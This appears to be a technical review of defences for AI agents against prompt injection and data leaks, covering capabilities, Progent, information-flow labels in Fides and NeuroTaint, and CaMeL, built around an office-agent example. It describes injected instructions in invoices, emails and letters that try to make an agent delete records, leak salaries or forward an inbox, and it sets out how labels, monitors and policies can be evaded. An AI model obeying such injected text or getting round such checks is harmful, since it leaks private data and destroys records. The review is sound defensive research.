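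Tymshare lost its billing records through a write that its rules allowed, much as the office agent could empty the ledger with `write_file`. Hardy rejects several possible checks on the file name. Refusing output to other directories would block ordinary use, and refusing output to SYSX would block people entitled to write there. Checking only for `(SYSX)BILL` would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file had also grown to need fourteen logical operators. Each new permission opened holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones.

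Hardy says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It was supposed to write statistics with its own authority and debugging output with the user's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. A new system call let programs choose between the two. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the call only worked for files.

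With capabilities, the compiler holds one reference to the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. Lecture slides that share Hardy's title, *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do this in modern Unix. In their version, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and gives the compiler the open file rather than its name.

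In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call the underlying problem ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Replacing such doors with locks and keys isn't quite enough, because a compiler that tried all its keys on every door would still have overwritten the billing file.

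An office agent that can email anyone from an employee's account is also a deputy with ambient authority. It can take an address from an invoice and use the employee's authority to send mail there. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. If the agent instead holds a capability that lets it email only one supplier, it cannot send mail to any other address in an invoice.

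A programmer can write the compiler so that statistics always go to one reference and debugging output to the other. A language model instead chooses a reference at each call, based on a conversation that an attacker may have partly written. Capabilities limit the damage a confused agent can do, but an attacker can still trick an agent that holds references to two suppliers' addresses into writing to the wrong one.

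### Attenuation, delegation and revocation

Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one, such as a read-only reference from one that also allows writing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that the holder should be able to derive a weaker capability to pass on, but never a stronger one. Its practical example is the macaroon, a digital credential to which conditions can be added, such as an expiry time. Each added condition can only reduce what the credential permits.

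Delegation means passing a capability to another program. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can do this only if it already holds a capability for the recipient. For example, to give Bob access to Carol, Alice must hold capabilities for both, because she sends her capability for Carol in a message that travels through her capability for Bob. A transfer therefore can't connect two programs unless a chain of capabilities already connects them. To keep two agents apart, an operator has to make sure that no such chain links them.

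Revocation means withdrawing access later. Critics have argued that capabilities make this impossible, since nobody can reach into a program and take a reference back. Miller and colleagues answer with a method that Redell described in 1974:

1. Alice creates a forwarder, a small program that passes every message it receives on to Carol.
2. She gives Bob a reference to the forwarder and keeps the control that switches it off.
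3. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were Carol, and may pass it on to Ted.
4. Alice switches it off. Bob and Ted still hold their references, but the references no longer lead anywhere.

An agent's host could create a forwarder for each task and switch it off when the task ends. This would stop further reading by the agent and by any other agent that had received a copy, but it couldn't take back figures already read.

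A second criticism, which matters more for agents, is Boebert's 1984 argument that capability systems can't keep secrets from flowing to programs with lower clearance. In his example, a low-clearance program has a capability to write to a low-level memory area and stores it in that same area. A high-clearance program is allowed to read the area, so it can take the capability and use it to write secrets where the first program can read them. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can copy a capability wherever they can copy data, and that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

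A language model handles everything as text, including any secrets it is shown. If the agent's access to a folder consists of a secret web link, and the link appears in the conversation, the agent can email it to an outsider, who can then open the folder. The host should keep the real reference hidden and show the model only a local name, such as `supplier_mail`, that means nothing outside the session. Dennis and Van Horn's programs similarly referred to capabilities by their positions in a list.

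### The office agent with handles

Suppose the employee asks the agent to answer a supplier's question about its July invoice. The firm still keeps `salaries.csv` in `/hr`, while the ledger and the invoices are in the shared folder. Rather than start from nine tools and deny some, the host starts from nothing and adds two capabilities, or handles, as programmers often call such references:

| Handle | What the agent can do with it |
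|---|---|
| `folder` | List and read the files in the shared folder |
| `supplier_mail` | Send a subject and a body to this supplier's address |

The model still makes ordinary tool calls, but each one must go through a handle. The recipient is no longer an argument, so the model can't change it. The file name is still an argument, so the host must refuse names and links that lead out of the folder. Otherwise the host would repeat the compiler's mistake on a small scale, by using its own authority to access whatever file the model names.

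Outcome A, the loss of the ledger, is now unreachable. Some call would have to overwrite, move or delete the file, but one handle only reads files and the other only sends mail, so no series of calls can do it. The operator can establish this by checking what two handles do, without having to think of every destructive tool. If the supplier of the file tools later adds `share_file`, the agent will have no handle for it. This all depends on the code behind each handle doing only what it is supposed to do.

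For the weekly update, the host can supply a handle that can only append lines to `ledger.csv`. This replaces the earlier rule that new text must begin with the ledger's current contents. For exchange rates, the host can supply a handle to one web page. The agent can still do all four of its regular jobs, whereas preventing both outcomes by denying whole tools made at least two of them impossible.

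Outcome B, the leak of salary figures, depends on which handles the agent holds at the same time:

| Task | Handles held together | Can salaries reach an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a supplier | Read the shared folder, mail one supplier | No, if no file in the folder contains salaries |
| Answering a question about pay | Read `/hr`, show text to the employee | No |
| Updating the ledger | Read the shared folder, add to the ledger | No |
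| Telling the auditor the total wage bill | Read `/hr`, mail the auditor | Yes |

The first row needs its condition because a handle for a file doesn't control copies of the file's contents, such as the pay summary in `notes.txt`. The agent can't create such a copy while answering a pay question, because it holds no handle that writes to the folder.

The last row shows that capabilities don't solve the problem of combination. The covering condition for deny rules still applies to whatever the operator grants. Reading the salaries and mailing an outsider still make a sufficient set, however carefully the host restricts each handle. An operator who gives one agent every handle it might need during the day has the same problem as with deny rules. Capabilities help because someone has to state which handles each task may hold, and the resulting sets are small enough to check.

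*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves this limit formally. The paper proposes capabilities for agents that delegate parts of a job to other agents, with attenuation at each step and revocation that reaches every agent further down the chain. It proves that attenuation prevents leaks to unauthorised outside recipients and stops agents from gaining authority as they pass it along. But it also proves that a monitor ignoring both the content and the quantity of what passes through can't prevent leaks to an authorised recipient outside the firm's control. In the office example, a monitor that sees only which handle is in use can't distinguish an email containing the total wage bill from one containing a single person's salary. Even if every email had a fixed text, the agent could convey a figure by how many emails it sent.

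One remedy is the protected procedure, which goes back to Dennis and Van Horn. A program can call such a procedure without gaining access to anything the procedure uses. The host could write one called `wage_total`, which alone holds the right to read `salaries.csv` and returns only the sum. An agent with `wage_total` and a handle for mailing the auditor can do the job without reading any individual salary. The firm would still have to decide that the sum may be sent out, and the difference between totals from before and after a hire can reveal what the new employee earns.

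In both versions, a list of who can reach what would show a path from the agent to the salary file. The versions differ in how the program between the agent and the file behaves. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses overlooked this behavior, and so "proved" that capability systems could not enforce policies that they can in fact enforce.

Writing such a procedure for every task that mixes private data with outside recipients would take a lot of work, and some tasks are too open-ended for it. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a capability-based agent runtime that also separately checks where information would flow in each operation.

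### Three mechanisms that get confused

Papers on agents use "capability" and related terms for several different things. Agent libOS uses references that carry rights, roughly in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. Other systems write a list of permitted calls for each task, which can closely resemble a set of handles. CaMeL, PACE and ChainCaps instead attach tags to data to limit what may be done with it.

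For one agent at one moment, a list of permitted calls can match a set of handles exactly. A rule that allows `send_email` only to the supplier's address permits the same emails as `supplier_mail`. Miller and colleagues warn that the two approaches are still not equivalent, because they differ in how permissions change. Lists are usually attached to a user account, while a capability system can give every running program its own rights and let it pass some of them on. A list also keeps the name separate from the right to use it, so the model still supplies an address and the operator's rule has to recognise every form the address might take.

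In either approach, someone has to turn "answer the supplier's question" into exact permissions before the agent has read the question. The operator could prepare sets of handles in advance for the office's regular jobs, but when a request comes in that nobody foresaw, a person or a model has to write the permissions on the spot.

### Progent: a model writes the policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a list of rules for each task, covering tool names and arguments, an approach the paper calls privilege control. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions, such as a number below a limit, a value on a list or text that fits a pattern. A rule also states whether, after a refusal, the agent stops, the user decides, or the model receives an explanation and can try something else. Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules,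 and refuses any call that matches neither. For the supplier's question, two allow rules would be enough, one for reading the shared folder and one for mailing the supplier.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. That isn't always enough, as the paper's own example shows:

1. A user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
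2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes a wider policy that allows reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack.
3. The agent learns that the account is called `alice`. The model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to `alice`.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent refuses the call.

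In steps 2 and 4, text in an email contains a request for more authority. Only the first request is legitimate, but a rule based on the text's source couldn't distinguish them. Progent therefore requires approval for every expansion of authority. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows no call the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this for each tool. Any other update counts as an expansion, including one that swaps one permission for another. Injected text may lead the model to propose a dangerous rule, but the rule can't take effect without approval.

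Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a 2024 version of GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of policies. The attack success rate depended on how they handled approvals:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

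Task completion stayed about as high as without a defence. But the headline figure of 1.0% comes from the setting where every expansion went through, so the solver's check had no effect. The figure measures how well GPT-4o judged what each task needed, not how well the guarantee works. Automatically refusing all expansions was slightly safer.

The zero in the last row also depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never approve unrestricted money transfers and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. Users of Claude Code, who approve 93% of its prompts, may be less alert. But only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have far fewer requests to consider than if every call needed approval.

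On ASB, another collection of simulated attacks, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules reduced the rate to zero. When other models wrote the policies on AgentDojo, the rate stayed below 5%.

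They also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as injected text telling it to allow every tool, again with automatic approval. These raised the success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but the result is based on only three kinds of attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile tool results may still lead the update step to loosen a policy, and that handwritten policies are prone to error too.

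Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo, both of which use injected text to steer the agent to a different but genuine hotel. Progent also wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a salary to an auditor it is allowed to email. Progent can also run as a proxy, which requires no change to the agent, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent.

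An operator can add generic policies, which apply to every task and take precedence over the model's policies. The paper claims that the combined policy never allows more than the generic policy alone. Its algorithm contradicts this, because a generic policy by itself refuses any call it doesn't mention, while the combined policy allows that call if the task's policy does. The model can neither unblock a call that a generic policy forbids nor block one that a generic policy allows. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues used a generic policy to allow read-only tools they considered non-sensitive. If an office operator put `read_file` in that group, the salary file would be readable during every task.

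The check for expansions can miss unsafe combinations of permissions. Narrowing a safe policy leaves it safe, but widening it may not, even if the added permission is harmless by itself. Suppose the agent is answering a question about pay and asks for permission to email the auditor. The firm emails the auditor every month, so the employee has no reason to connect the request with the task's existing permission to read `/hr`. The approval has to cover the whole enlarged policy. Before asking the employee, the host could run the closure check on the old and new permissions together and show that the agent would be able to email salary figures outside the firm.

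## Information-flow control: tracking where data came from

A handle for emailing the auditor limits who receives the text but not where the text came from. Information-flow control also checks the text's origin. Software labels every piece of data, carries the labels along as tools copy and mix the data, and checks them at each sink.

### Labels, their order and the join

Dorothy Denning gave the method its standard mathematical form in 1976. Her model has a set of labels, an ordering that determines which way data may flow, and a rule for labelling mixed data. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret. Data may flow from public to secret but not back, and a mixture of the two is secret.

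*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) also describes labels that list who may read the data. Suppose the office labels the July invoice {employee, director, supplier} and `salaries.csv` {employee, director}. A text that draws on both may go only to people on both lists, so its label is {employee, director}.

This combined label is called the join. The notation *a* ⊑ *b* means that label *b* is at least as restrictive as label *a*, and the join *a* ⊔ *b* is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a join and a meet, its counterpart in the other direction, but tracking needs only the join. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the lists. At the sink, an email may go out only if every recipient is on the resulting list.

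Outcome B, the leak of salary figures, fails this check however many tools lie between the file and the email:

1. `read_file` returns the salaries with the label {employee, director}.
2. `summarize` shortens them. Its output gets the join of its inputs, which is the same label.
3. `write_file` saves the summary as `notes.txt`, and the host records the label for that file.
4. In a later session, the agent reads `notes.txt` and mixes it with text from the invoice. The join is again {employee, director}.
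5. The agent tries to email the result to the supplier. The supplier is not on the list, so the host refuses.

The two-state rule about `/hr` failed at step 4 because the new session reset its state. Like that rule, labels allow Tuesday's email and block Wednesday's identical one, even if the model rounds or translates the figures.

### Confidentiality, integrity and noninterference

Lists of readers protect confidentiality, which concerns who may learn something. Integrity concerns who may have influenced it. The simplest integrity labels are trusted and untrusted, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. Each piece of data can carry both kinds of label:

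| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| `salaries.csv` | Trusted | Employee, director |
| The supplier's invoice | Untrusted | Employee, director, supplier |
| A text that draws on all three | Untrusted | Employee, director |

Reader lists can refuse a leak, while integrity labels can refuse an action that an outsider's text may have prompted.

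The strictest goal for such a system is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. As Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, puts it for agents, any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an outside observer. If *p* stands for the public inputs and *s* and *s′* for any two versions of the secrets, then:

view(*p*, *s*) = view(*p*, *s′*)

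Wednesday's email violates this because its text changes with the salary. For integrity, the two runs differ in their untrusted inputs, and their trusted results must be the same.

Few useful agents could satisfy noninterference. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free hours. The user wants these replies, but they depend on a private calendar, so noninterference forbids them. It would also forbid the office agent to tell the auditor the total wage bill.

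### Why a language model spreads labels

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each variable. If the program adds a price and a tax, the sum depends only on those two numbers. But a language model processes the whole conversation at once, and any word it writes may depend on any part of it. The cautious approach is to assume, as FORGE does, that each reply carries the join of all the labels in the conversation.

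As under the two-state rule, one question about pay would then stop the office agent from emailing anyone outside the firm for the rest of the conversation. After the agent read one invoice, the host would refuse every action that requires trusted input. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with an agent that used GPT-4o. Without checks, the agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. With cautious labels and checks, it completed 37.5%, even with no attack.

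One remedy is to narrow what the reply depends on. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and co-workers that looks for the messages that influenced a reply, then has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone. The new reply can carry a less restrictive label because the model wrote it without the other messages. The selection may still reveal a little about the messages left out.

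### Fides hides data from the model

Costa and colleagues built a different remedy into their own system, Fides. Its central part is the planner, the program that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Suppose the employee gives the agent a supplier's address and asks it to email the total of the July invoice there:

1. The request enters the conversation as trusted and public.
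2. The model calls `read_file`. The invoice is untrusted, so adding it would make the whole conversation untrusted. The planner stores the text in its own memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#invoice`.
3. The model can't see the total, so it uses a tool called `query_llm`. This passes the invoice to a second model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as `#total` with the invoice's label.
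4. The model calls `send_email` with the address and `#total` as the body.
5. The planner replaces the name with its content, and the policy engine checks the labels. The decision to send and the address both come from a trusted conversation, and the supplier may read the total. The email goes out.

A hidden instruction in the invoice reaches only the second model. It can make the answer wrong, but it can't make the agent call a different tool. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. Fides adds labels, so the planner hides only data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The first model still sees everything else.

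The same method could also help keep data confidential. If the planner hid the salary figures too, the agent could answer a question about pay by putting a variable name in its reply for the host to replace with the figure. The conversation would stay public, so the note to the auditor could still go out afterwards. In their tests, however, Costa and colleagues hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was secret.

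Sometimes the model has to see the data it read before it can choose the next step. In one Fides example, the user asks for three emails to be read and a calendar event to be created if any of them contains a meeting request. The planner can restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer, then use a tool called `inspect` to show that answer to the first model. This makes the conversation untrusted, but Fides can also include the data's type in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text, because one bit is very unlikely to carry an instruction.

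### What Fides stopped, and what it cost

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks, set in a simulated office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with all the attacks in its setting. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on.

AgentDojo's scoring still counted three attacks as successful in the last case. Costa and colleagues reclassified such results by hand because the policy had blocked the call or permitted it as harmless, or because the attack changed only what the agent wrote. For example, an injected text that makes the agent praise a destination to the user violates no policy. The zero therefore means that no attack produced a call the policies forbid. The labels were also as good as they could be, because the experimenters marked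 a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the collection used it, whereas an operator doesn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

The checks cost a good deal of work, even when there was no attack. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed, with a simple average of the four settings:

| Model and protection | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
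| GPT-4o, none | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels and checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, Fides | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, none | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, labels and checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, Fides | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Hiding data recovers part of the loss caused by cautious labels, and it recovers more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, than with GPT-4o. The remaining loss with o1 is 23 percentage points, which is a lot for an operator to give up, though Costa and colleagues call it modest. Some of the loss occurred because the models confused variable names or read data they didn't need. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

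The policies cause the rest of the loss. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the correct tool calls depend on what the agent reads. One banking task is to open a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy is meant to prevent this when the file is untrusted, so even a better model can't complete the task without breaking the policy.

Microsoft released Fides in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports, one of which tells it to post the contents of a password file as a comment. The agent can read the file, but reading it marks the conversation as private, and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data.

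### NeuroTaint estimates influence

Instead of assuming that everything in a conversation influenced a call, software can try to find out what did. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after a run. It links sources to later calls in a graph that it keeps from one session to the next. At each call to a sensitive tool, it looks for evidence in this order:

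1. It checks whether a unique marker, which it had added to the source text, appears in the call.
2. It checks how much of the source's wording the call repeats.
3. It compares the meanings of the source and the call numerically, first for the whole source and then for short passages.
4. If none of this shows a link, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral.

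The last step checks for influence that leaves no trace in the text, such as when a web page changes which tool the agent uses. This is similar to comparing two runs, as in the definition of noninterference, except that a model predicts the outcome of the second run.

Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios to test this, half of them with a real flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly, and missed 13 real flows. A baseline modelled on Fides missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. False alarms are expected from a cautious tracker, but the misses are surprising because labelling the whole conversation catches any flow within one session. Forty of the misses came from four agent frameworks on which the baseline flagged nothing. That suggests a problem with how the baseline ran there, so the comparison is poor evidence about Fides itself.

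A cautious tracker with correct labels errs only by refusing too much, and that guarantee justifies the extra refusals. NeuroTaint lacks this guarantee because it estimates flows, so it can miss real ones as well as report false ones. An attacker who knows the method can look for wording that falls below its thresholds. The model in step 4 also reads the conversation containing the attacker's text, which could influence its output. Because NeuroTaint works from finished logs, it can't block anything. An operator could still use it to find leaks in old sessions, or to learn which flows occur in ordinary work before writing policies for them.

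### Leaks through the choice of calls

Fides doesn't guarantee noninterference either. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which requires that the publicly visible effects of any fixed series of tool calls do not depend on the secrets. This property doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from which calls the agent chose to make.

Information that travels through such choices is an implicit flow. Suppose the agent sees a colleague's salary and looks up the exchange rate only if it exceeds 4,000. The request to the rate page doesn't contain the salary and its address never changes, but whoever runs the page can learn something from whether the request arrives. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing all such flows would essentially mean refusing every publicly visible call after the agent had read any secret. They allow these flows, as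 earlier trackers for phones and web browsers did, because copying data directly leaks far more than one choice does.

Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refusal can also reveal information. If the agent learns from the refusal that a protected record exists and then mentions this in an email, no label stops the email, because the refused call returned no data to label. Chinaei's system records each refusal and treats the next call as influenced by it. This also blocks harmless calls that follow a refusal. Chinaei tested the system on only three scenarios. An operator could make refusal messages less specific, but this would give the agent less help finding a permitted way to do its job.

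### Who may release data

The total wage bill depends on every salary, so its label excludes the auditor. The agent can't do this part of its work unless somebody declassifies the total, which means deliberately loosening the restrictions on it.

As tested, Fides allows `send_email` if the recipients may read the text or if the conversation is trusted. The reason for the second condition is that a release no outsider could have influenced is presumably intended. This would let the employee have the agent send the auditor the wage bill. But like FORGE's policy against leaks, it would also let the agent send out a salary by mistake if it had read no untrusted text. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that requires both conditions, but they used it only for the tool that adds participants to calendar events.

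A policy can also limit how much information it releases, for example to one yes-or-no answer. But thirteen such answers are enough to identify any whole-number salary below 8,192, so the policy would have to count them.

A person can approve each release, and Microsoft's version of Fides can turn a refused call into a request for approval. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the approval covers the next use of the sending tool with any arguments, so an injected call uses it first to send private data. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents this, but still leaves a small leak to an observer who can time the messages.

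The user may also have no right to approve sharing the data. The office employee may be allowed to read colleagues' salaries without having the right to disclose them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels sensitive records with their owner and helps the agent ask that owner for consent. Software outside the conversation checks every call that writes or shares data, even if the agent never asked for consent. When it has to decide whether a proposed text discloses a protected record, it gives both to a separate language model that doesn't see the conversation.

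In tests by Shim and colleagues, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. Whether the check runs no longer depends on a model that an outsider can talk to, but the comparison itself still depends on a model's judgement. The researchers also exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider.

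Dongol tries to avoid writing a release policy. He compares the agent with a hypothetical twin that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin wouldn't also reveal. The calendar assistant meets this definition because the twin would reveal the same free hours in response to a genuine meeting request.

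Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the plan is fixed before that read, that each injection makes one call, and that the attacker can't time the messages. An office agent under this rule could read the supplier's invoice but not reply to it. That loss doesn't affect relative security, because the twin can't reply either. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call also passes the test.

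### Wrong or missing labels

All these guarantees assume correct labels. In Microsoft's release, tool output that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. The host would then let the agent email that output to anyone and let instructions in it trigger any tool call. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and secret would be safer, for the same reason that an allow list is safer than a deny list. But it would also block more work until someone had labelled every tool, and Microsoft has asked users whether they would accept that.

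Labels can also be wrong when nobody has forgotten anything. Fides normally treats the user's messages as trusted and public, so if the office employee pastes a colleague's salary into the conversation, the figure is labelled public and the agent may send it to a supplier. Costa and colleagues infer the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention upgrading a document to trusted after a filter finds no injected instructions in it. If the filter misses some, the label is wrong, and they warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee.

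### Harms that need no secret

The firm can lose its ledger (outcome A) without any secret leaving, so lists of readers don't help. Integrity labels help if an outsider's text causes the loss. If an invoice in the conversation contains an instruction to delete `ledger.csv`, the conversation is untrusted and the host refuses the call. But if the employee asks the agent to tidy the folder and the agent mistakes the ledger for clutter, the host allows the deletion because everything behind that decision is trusted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make such mistakes even when all its data is trusted.

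Whether the weekly update works safely also depends on which inputs the integrity check covers. The new entries come from suppliers' invoices, so they are untrusted. Microsoft's sample `write_file` tool rejects all untrusted input, so an agent using it couldn't enter an invoice in the ledger. In the AgentDojo tests, the integrity check covered the decision to make a call but not the call's arguments. That version allows the update, but it can also allow a harmful write. Suppose the second model reads an invoice and then produces the whole new text of the ledger. A hostile invoice could make it return an empty text, and the first model, which is given only a variable name, would overwrite the accounts with it. The earlier rule that new text must begin with the ledger's current contents would block this write, whatever its labels.

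## Attaching permissions to the data itself

Some recent designs combine capabilities, which limit what a program can do, with information-flow labels, which follow data through every copy and summary. Each value an agent handles has a tag limiting what the agent may do with it, and anything made from the value inherits those limits. In the office example, the tag on the salary figures could let the agent show them to the employee but not send them outside the firm, no matter how many tools had handled them.

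CaMeL, ChainCaps and PACE all attach permissions to the data itself, but they differ greatly in how they treat text that a language model has written. Assuming that the model used everything it had read blocks useful work, but checking only for recognisable copies lets a reworded secret through.

### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. Like Fides, it keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. In Fides, that model chooses one action at a time, whereas in CaMeL it writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. An interpreter then runs the program. When the program needs information from an outside text, a second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns an answer.

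*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may access it. Each tool has a policy function, written in Python, that checks these tags before the tool runs.

Suppose the shared folder contains a supplier's letter, and the employee asks the agent to answer it from the firm's files. The first model could write this program, in which `ask` sends a question and some data to the second model:

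```
letter = read_file("letter.txt")
name   = ask("Which file has the answer?", letter)
file   = read_file(name)
reply  = ask("Answer the letter from this file.", letter, file)
send_email(supplier, "Your letter", reply)
```

An honest letter would lead to the July invoice. If the letter contains a hidden request for salaries, the attempt at outcome B goes like this:

1. The interpreter reads the letter. Its tag lets the employee, the director and the supplier read it.
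2. The second model follows the hidden request and returns `/hr/salaries.csv` as the name of the file.
3. The interpreter reads that file, whose tag lets only the employee and the director read it.
4. The second model writes a reply with salary figures in it. The reply inherits the limits of both its inputs, so only the employee and the director may read it.
5. The policy for `send_email` compares the recipient with the tag. The supplier is not a permitted reader, so the interpreter refuses the call.

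The attack reached step 5 without changing a line of the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control flow integrity means untrusted text can't change which calls the program contains, or their order and conditions. Data flow security means it can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the answers that decide between branches. Writing the program in advance provides only control flow integrity. A letter that asked the agent to forward the salaries to a stranger would fail because the program has no such call, but a letter that changes a file name works within the program, so the tags have to block it.

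The tag in step 4 has to cover both inputs because, as Dongol points out, an attacker who corrupts the second model's answer can make it depend on anything in the same query, including secrets. But the interpreter tracks exactly which values went into each query. If the same program also emailed the auditor about Thursday's meeting, that email would inherit no tag from the salary file. A tracker that labels a whole conversation could not make this distinction.

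Secrets can still leak through implicit flows, as in Tallam and Miller's example of a loop that requests a web page n times, where n is secret. An attacker can't add such a loop to a CaMeL program, but an ordinary request might produce one. Tallam and Miller suggest that whenever a loop depends on a secret, the interpreter should either block calls that change anything or ask the user to confirm them. They also warn that an error that occurs only for certain values of a secret can reveal one bit about it.

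### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's planning model has to foresee every step, so CaMeL can't follow instructions that the agent finds along the way, even when the user wants it to. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that newer designs relax this limit by returning restricted answers, such as true or false or a choice from a fixed list, to the planning model.

Foerster and colleagues tested advance planning on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The first model writes its program without access to the screen, so the program has to include a branch for every possible pop-up and missed click. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. In a given run, about half of the steps were unused fallbacks. On OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks, the method retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without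 it.

It also allowed what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the program has a branch for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that imitates one can get the program to click on it. CaMeL's policies are little help here because, although a policy can describe when an email is acceptable, a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out, so their results cover the fixed program without the tags.

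Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL as a whole completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks, but the source they cite is an unrelated paper on poisoned training data, so the figure deserves little weight. They also estimate that using two models doubles the number of model calls, and that an agent reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The true increase must depend on the task, since an ordinary agent also calls its model again after each tool result.

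A newer set of tests comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, who ran CaMeL as a rival to their own system. The table gives percentages for AgentDojo, with the attack success rate for whichever of three types of attack worked best:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.59 | 35.14 | 48.00 | 0.32 |
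| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.68 | 60.04 | 99.84 | 28.14 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 73.77 | 57.02 | 100 | 36.09 |

CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by 16 to 27 percentage points. On AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks often require following instructions from third parties, it completed none of the tasks with two of the models and 3.75% with the other. A fixed program should do badly on such tasks, but the zeros may also mean that the test version of CaMeL did not work properly on AgentDyn.

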